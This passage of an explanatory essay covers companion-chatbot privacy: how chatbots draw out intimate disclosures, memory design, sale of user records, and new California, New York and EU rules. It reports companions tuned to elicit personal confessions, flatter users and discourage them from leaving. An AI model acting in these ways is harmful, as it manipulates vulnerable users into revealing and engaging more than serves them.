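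That argument applies only to people who still use the app. The company reported 12 million monthly users worldwide. Even if all of them were American and had one account each, more than 9 million of the 21.6 million American accounts would be inactive. The owners of those accounts may have left years ago and forgotten what they wrote, and they gain nothing when a new company takes over their conversations. The buyer could keep the service running for active users by transferring each person's history only when they next log in and agree.

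The court could attach conditions to the sale, and the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe is a recent precedent. The buyer promised to keep the company's privacy policy and let customers delete their data, and the judge approved the sale. But the buyer was a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, who had her own reasons to reassure customers. Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain Character.AI's standards, but unless the court or the final contract makes that promise binding, users will have little to enforce if the new owner abandons it or goes bankrupt too.

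## What design and law can limit

A design or legal measure can change what a company tunes the system for, which questions the system asks, what it remembers, or what happens to the record. A measure that works at one of these steps may do nothing at the others. For example, banning the sale of Ana's conversation would not stop her companion from asking about Mark, although the company would have less to sell if the companion never asked.

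In 2025, California and New York each passed a law that mainly requires companion chatbot companies to tell users that they aren't talking to a person and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. These laws don't limit what a chatbot may ask or what a company may do with the answer. In September and October 2026, the governors of both states signed stricter laws to protect minors. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of California's, known as Adam's Law, applies from July 2027. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that the California law probably covers some general assistants as well as companion apps, because it defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, whatever its purpose.

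### What the system is tuned for

A company running an A/B test could count personal disclosures as well as messages. In the earlier example of the woman texting her brother, this would have shown that the closing questions led people to reveal much more and talk for longer. The company could then check whether people got better help in return, and drop the questions if they didn't.

Software can count intimate disclosures, as it did in the twelve-chatbot trial, and the company need only keep the totals. The company should also look beyond the average, in case a new version leads a few lonely users to disclose a great deal. The count is better used as a warning than as a target, because minimizing it might produce a chatbot that changes the subject whenever someone mentions a death. A company could also misuse the count to find the version that draws out the most disclosure. No published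 test shows whether keeping such a count would change what a company releases.

Legislators have mostly avoided regulating what chatbots are optimised for. A 2025 draft would have banned "reward systems that foster addictive engagement", according to a California Legislature analysis, but the law that passed has no such ban. A June 2026 draft of Adam's Law defined a reply as sycophantic if it validated the user mainly to optimise engagement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The final version instead targets praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context". A prosecutor can judge that from a transcript, but would need a company's internal records to prove what it optimised for. New York's new law bans outputs that optimise engagement only if they override the chatbot's safety guardrails.

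Adam's Law limits some common results of engagement tuning. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a child can by default use a company's chatbots for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and gets no push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often, which would cover many of the appeals that De Freitas and colleagues found when users said goodbye. Adults get these protections only if a company applies them to everyone instead of checking ages.

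### Which questions it asks

A company could instruct its chatbot to ask a personal question only when different answers would lead to different help. How long someone has had a rash changes the advice, so the chatbot should ask. The rule is less useful when a person simply wants to talk, because almost any answer changes what a good listener would say next.

In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, changing only the chatbot's instructions had a large effect on how much people revealed, so an instruction to ask for less personal information would probably have some effect too. Nobody has published a test of such an instruction on a commercial companion, or measured how much help users would lose.

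A new New York law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bans "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote. It protects users under 18 and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked by an approved method. It covers nearly any chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation, including general assistants. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

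New York's 2025 law used such questions to define an AI companion and didn't restrict them. Under the definition, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, a system counts as an AI companion only if it asks them, remembers the user and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. A company could therefore argue that the 2025 law, including its suicide procedure, doesn't apply to a chatbot that never asks such questions.

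Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the Associated Press that it is unclear under the new law "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). If a boy writes that he has failed an exam and the chatbot asks how he feels about it, a prosecutor could call the question unsolicited, while the company could call it a direct response. The attorney general can issue regulations that might settle such cases, but until then a cautious company may have its chatbot ask no questions.

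Adam's Law restricts some chatbot behavior that could make a child more willing to answer emotional questions, but it doesn't ban the questions themselves. Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

### One request and two replies

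Suppose three weeks after telling her companion about the miscarriage, Ana asks it to help her get out of her friend Jess's baby shower on Saturday. "I just can't face it," she adds.

An unrestrained companion might reply, "Of course you can't, so soon after losing the baby. How are you coping? Have you told Mark yet?" It would then offer to write the message after they had talked. A restrained companion might write the message straight away: "Jess, I'm so sorry, but I can't make it on Saturday. I hope it's a lovely afternoon." It might add that Ana doesn't have to give a reason and that they can talk about it if she wants.

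The unrestrained companion doesn't need an answer to either of its questions to write the message to Jess. If Ana replies that she still hasn't told Mark because she is afraid he will blame her, she will have disclosed this because the companion asked. The restrained companion also uses the information about the miscarriage, but it does so without mentioning it, by leaving out the usual promise to come and meet the baby. Its offer to talk may still lead Ana to disclose something, but she can ignore an offer more easily than a question about her husband.

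The restrained reply could also be worse for Ana. She may have mentioned that she couldn't face the party in the hope that someone would ask why. A direct question about Mark might finally get her to tell him, and a good friend might well ask it.

If Ana lived in New York and hadn't proved her age, the new law would forbid the unrestrained reply, at least for bringing up the miscarriage. Read literally, the law would also forbid the restrained reply. It bars a chatbot from using information about a user's health or personal matters that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session, and the restrained companion used such information to decide what to leave out. A companion that obeyed the law couldn't take the miscarriage into account, so it might suggest that Ana offer to visit when the baby comes.

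### What it remembers

*Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026), a study of companion memory, focuses on the difference between using a memory and mentioning it. The researchers interviewed users of virtual characters and AI companions about times when a companion had remembered, forgotten or brought something up. One user was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked "are you okay?" because the user had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while others wanted to inspect and correct what it had stored.

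Guo and colleagues concluded that a companion needs separate permissions to keep information, to use it and to mention it. They wrote a set of instructions that has the model check several things about each stored item:

1. Whether it is still true and concerns the right person.
2. Whether the user has permitted this use.
3. Whether it would improve the reply.
4. Whether this is the right moment for it.
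5. How much it really supports, since one bad night doesn't make someone an insomniac.

The model then ignores the item, uses it silently, mentions it, or asks first. If it asks, the question must not reveal the content. "Shall we talk about your miscarriage?" would fail because Ana might be showing someone her screen.

In a test of the instructions, five language models each replied to 80 invented situations twice, once with the full instructions and once with only brief rules. Two other models then judged the 400 pairs of replies. One judge preferred the reply written with the full instructions in 36.5% of pairs and the reply written with the brief rules in 21.3%. For the other judge, the figures were 50.8% and 28.0%. Each judge had no clear preference in the remaining pairs.

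In one situation, a user had just finished an exam after two anxious weeks and wanted ideas for a relaxing evening. With the brief rules, the model suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the worries about failing, which reminded the user of both. With the full instructions, it congratulated the user and suggested a meal, a film or a walk. Both judges preferred the second reply.

The evidence is preliminary, because no person rated the replies. Much of the advantage may also have come from the instructions' general advice on conversation. When Guo and colleagues removed only the parts about memory in a further test on two of the models, the full instructions beat the shortened version by just 5.6 and 7.5 percentage points. Each situation ended after one reply, so the study can't show whether restraint changes what people go on to disclose. The model also still receives the whole history,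 so instructions can't guarantee that a memory stays out of a reply. A company that wanted that guarantee would have to remove the memory from the model's input.

Adam's Law turns memory off for children by default, and only a parent can turn it on. Users aged 16 and over can reopen old conversations, provided the company doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. Parents can't override New York's twelve-hour limit.

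Neither rule requires companies to delete anything. New York's law restricts the use of sensitive information about a minor's health, but not its storage. Governor Kathy Hochul nevertheless said that chatbots would no longer be allowed "to keep sensitive information" of this kind, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The June draft of Adam's Law would have required companies to delete children's conversations within 48 hours by default, but the legislature dropped this requirement from the final version.

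### What happens to the record

Users can limit the record themselves if they notice what they are about to send. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested a panel that appears when someone tries to send a message containing details such as names, addresses or Social Security numbers. It offers to delete each detail, replace it with a fake one or make it vaguer. The tool checks each message in the user's browser, before anything reaches the company.

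Ten computer science students used an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks such as searching a lease and drafting emails. In the first session, none of them anonymised personal details or used the chatbot's privacy settings. In the second, they also had a panel that flagged personal details, and eight anonymised at least some of what it flagged. Practice could explain part of the increase, since the panel always came second, but going from none to eight is a large change for a reminder that people could ignore.

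The study is weaker evidence about confessions, because the students were handling documents that the researchers had given them. The panel was designed to ignore health and financial details, and only one student consistently looked for details it had missed. In Ana's confession, it would have flagged Mark's name but not the miscarriage. She could easily change "Mark" to "my husband", but she couldn't remove the miscarriage and still confide what she came to say. Such tools can make it harder to identify the person confiding, but the confession remains just as intimate.

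Protection at one step can also make people less careful at another. One student stopped anonymising details after opting out of model training and turning off memory, although the company would still have received every message.

A model that runs on the user's own phone could keep the conversation from the company, as long as the app didn't upload it. Such models are usually less capable than those on large servers. Encryption protects chatbot conversations less than it protects messages between friends. A messaging company can deliver encrypted messages without reading them, but a chatbot has to process the words themselves, usually on the company's servers. Apple and some other companies have built servers designed to stop even their own staff from reading what a model processes.

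None of these protections stops a companion from asking about Mark. They could even increase disclosure by making people feel safe, though nobody has published a test of this with encrypted or local companions. The nearest evidence is the study of the chatbot that promised to forget, in which people sometimes felt more comfortable but didn't clearly disclose more.

Adam's Law restricts how companies use what children disclose to chatbots more strictly than it restricts the conversations themselves. It bans companies from selling children's personal information gathered through a chatbot and from targeting advertisements using what a child reveals about herself. They can still match advertisements to a product interest she expresses during the session. A girl who asks about running shoes may therefore see an advertisement for them, but a company can't target her with diet pill advertisements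 because she said she hated her body.

Companies may otherwise use a child's information only where necessary for safety, legal duties or a service the child requested. They will probably argue that maintaining a service includes training the next model. The law lets children sue over actual harm from a chatbot's forbidden behaviour, but only public prosecutors can enforce the limits on data. Those limits also take effect too late to cover the Character.AI sale.

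The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives special protection to information about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion and political opinions. A company needs explicit consent or another specific exception to process such information. Ana's miscarriage would be covered, but her fear of Mark's reaction probably wouldn't, even though it may be what she most wants to hide.

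Under the regulation, companies should also collect only the personal data they need for their purpose. This could stop a budgeting chatbot from asking about a user's marriage. It does little to restrain a companion chatbot, because almost any personal fact seems relevant when the stated purpose is friendship.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer, Luka, under the GDPR to stop processing Italian users' data. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, finding that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for the processing, had explained it poorly and had not checked users' ages. Because processing includes collection, an order to stop can also keep a chatbot from drawing out disclosures, but only by shutting the service down. The authority didn't limit how a companion that complies with the law may question users.

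The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the questions chatbots ask. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a companion that threatened suicide unless the user revealed a secret, but it is very unlikely to cover a chatbot that a company had tuned to ask "How are you coping?"

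In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how their companion chatbots work. It asked how they make money from engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations. This kind of inquiry can lead to a report or later cases, but it doesn't itself forbid anything.

| Rule or action | Whom it protects | Reaches the drawing out? | Reaches later use? |
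|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, 2025 laws | All users | No | No |
| New York, 2026 law | Minors and users of unchecked age | Yes | Only use in later replies |
| Adam's Law | Minors | Indirectly | Yes |
| Italian action against Luka | Replika users in Italy | Not the manner of asking | Yes |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Nobody directly | No | No |
| General Data Protection Regulation | People in the EU | Barely, for a companion | Yes |
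| EU AI Act's manipulation ban | People in the EU | Only harmful manipulation | No |

An American adult who has proved her age gets little from the state chatbot laws beyond a notice that she is talking to a machine and a referral if she mentions suicide.

### A duty of confidence or a privilege

Some people want the law to treat conversations with AI more like conversations with a therapist. This could mean a duty of confidence, which would forbid the company to reveal what Ana said or use it against her. It could also mean a legal privilege, which would let Ana keep the conversation out of court. She would need both to keep her words out of a divorce case and stop the company from using them for advertising.

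The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed a broader version of the duty, in which companies holding intimate data would be "information fiduciaries" that owe users confidentiality, care and loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do. The duty of loyalty could cover what a companion asks as well as what the company does with the answers, because a loyal company couldn't have its companion ask about Mark just to keep Ana typing. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can hardly be loyal to its users when its profits depend on holding their attention and its directors also owe duties to shareholders. Their objection is a strong reason not to rely on companies' promises of loyalty, but it is weaker against a specific rule that a court can enforce, such as a ban on using confessions to sell things.

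In 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for conversations with AI to have the kind of protection that conversations with a therapist have. The US Supreme Court recognised the psychotherapy privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), largely because patients wouldn't speak frankly without it. The privilege was meant to encourage people to confide, which is reasonable when the listener must keep the secret and act in the patient's interest. A companion company has no such general duty, so a privilege alone could encourage people to tell it more while leaving it free to profit from what they said.

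A privilege could also shield companies from lawsuits by people they harm. Adam Raine, the teenager for whom California named Adam's Law, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, and their case relies on those conversations. If a company could claim the privilege itself, it might keep such evidence from a jury.

Giving the privilege to the user alone, who could waive it as a therapy patient can, would solve only part of the problem. Parents suing the company over a suicidal teenager's chats might also want to know how the chatbot had treated other suicidal teenagers, and the company could reply that those users hadn't waived their privilege. A court could order a sample of chats with identifying details removed, as one did in the publishers' case against OpenAI. Any privilege would probably need an exception for cases against the company,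 and it would be safer to add it to a duty of confidence than to replace that duty with it.

### What restraint can cost

A companion that asks and remembers less will sometimes be less helpful. In one of Guo and colleagues' test situations, a user was sleeping badly and felt frustrated by "that thing". The model had notes on two likely causes, a delayed project and a lease renewal. With only the brief rules, it offered both and asked the user which it was. With the full instructions, it said it couldn't guess and asked the user to identify the problem. Both judges preferred the first reply. Someone who is tired and upset would probably prefer not to explain everything again.

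Both states' 2025 laws require companies to respond when users express suicidal thoughts, and software can't detect such thoughts without reading what people write. If privacy limits prevented that detection, a suicidal user could die. A detector on the user's phone could display a crisis line without sending the company any information, but it couldn't alert a parent unless some information left the phone.

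Keeping someone safe can also require asking a very personal question. If a person writes that they have had enough, a clinician would ask directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves. A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues found no sign that asking this makes people more suicidal. New York's ban on unsolicited emotional questions has no explicit exception for this question, so a company worried about a $25,000 penalty might prefer a chatbot that only gives a crisis line number.

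Safety rules also create records. When a company finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, Adam's Law requires it to notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) mentions only the duty to alert parents, but the law allows either. If the company notifies a parent, or knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. These records may help a family find out what happened, but they are also the conversations a child would least want leaked.

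The age checks that these laws rely on also collect personal information. Eichen and Leong report that California's proposed rules would allow facial analysis, government identification, and cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor, but would not accept a user's own statement of age. New York requires companies to delete the information after the check and to offer at least one method that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Adults who want to confide in a companion anonymously may still hesitate to scan their faces first.

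The hardest conflict is over memory. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot on Monday night that he wants to die, and on Tuesday afternoon mentions that he is giving his guitar to his cousin. The second message is alarming only because of the first. New York's twelve-hour rule, read literally, would stop the chatbot from connecting them. The company could argue that the 2025 law, which the new one leaves in force, requires it to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. California avoids the conflict by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory. There, the chatbot could take Monday's message into account but could not freely bring up everything else the boy had told it.
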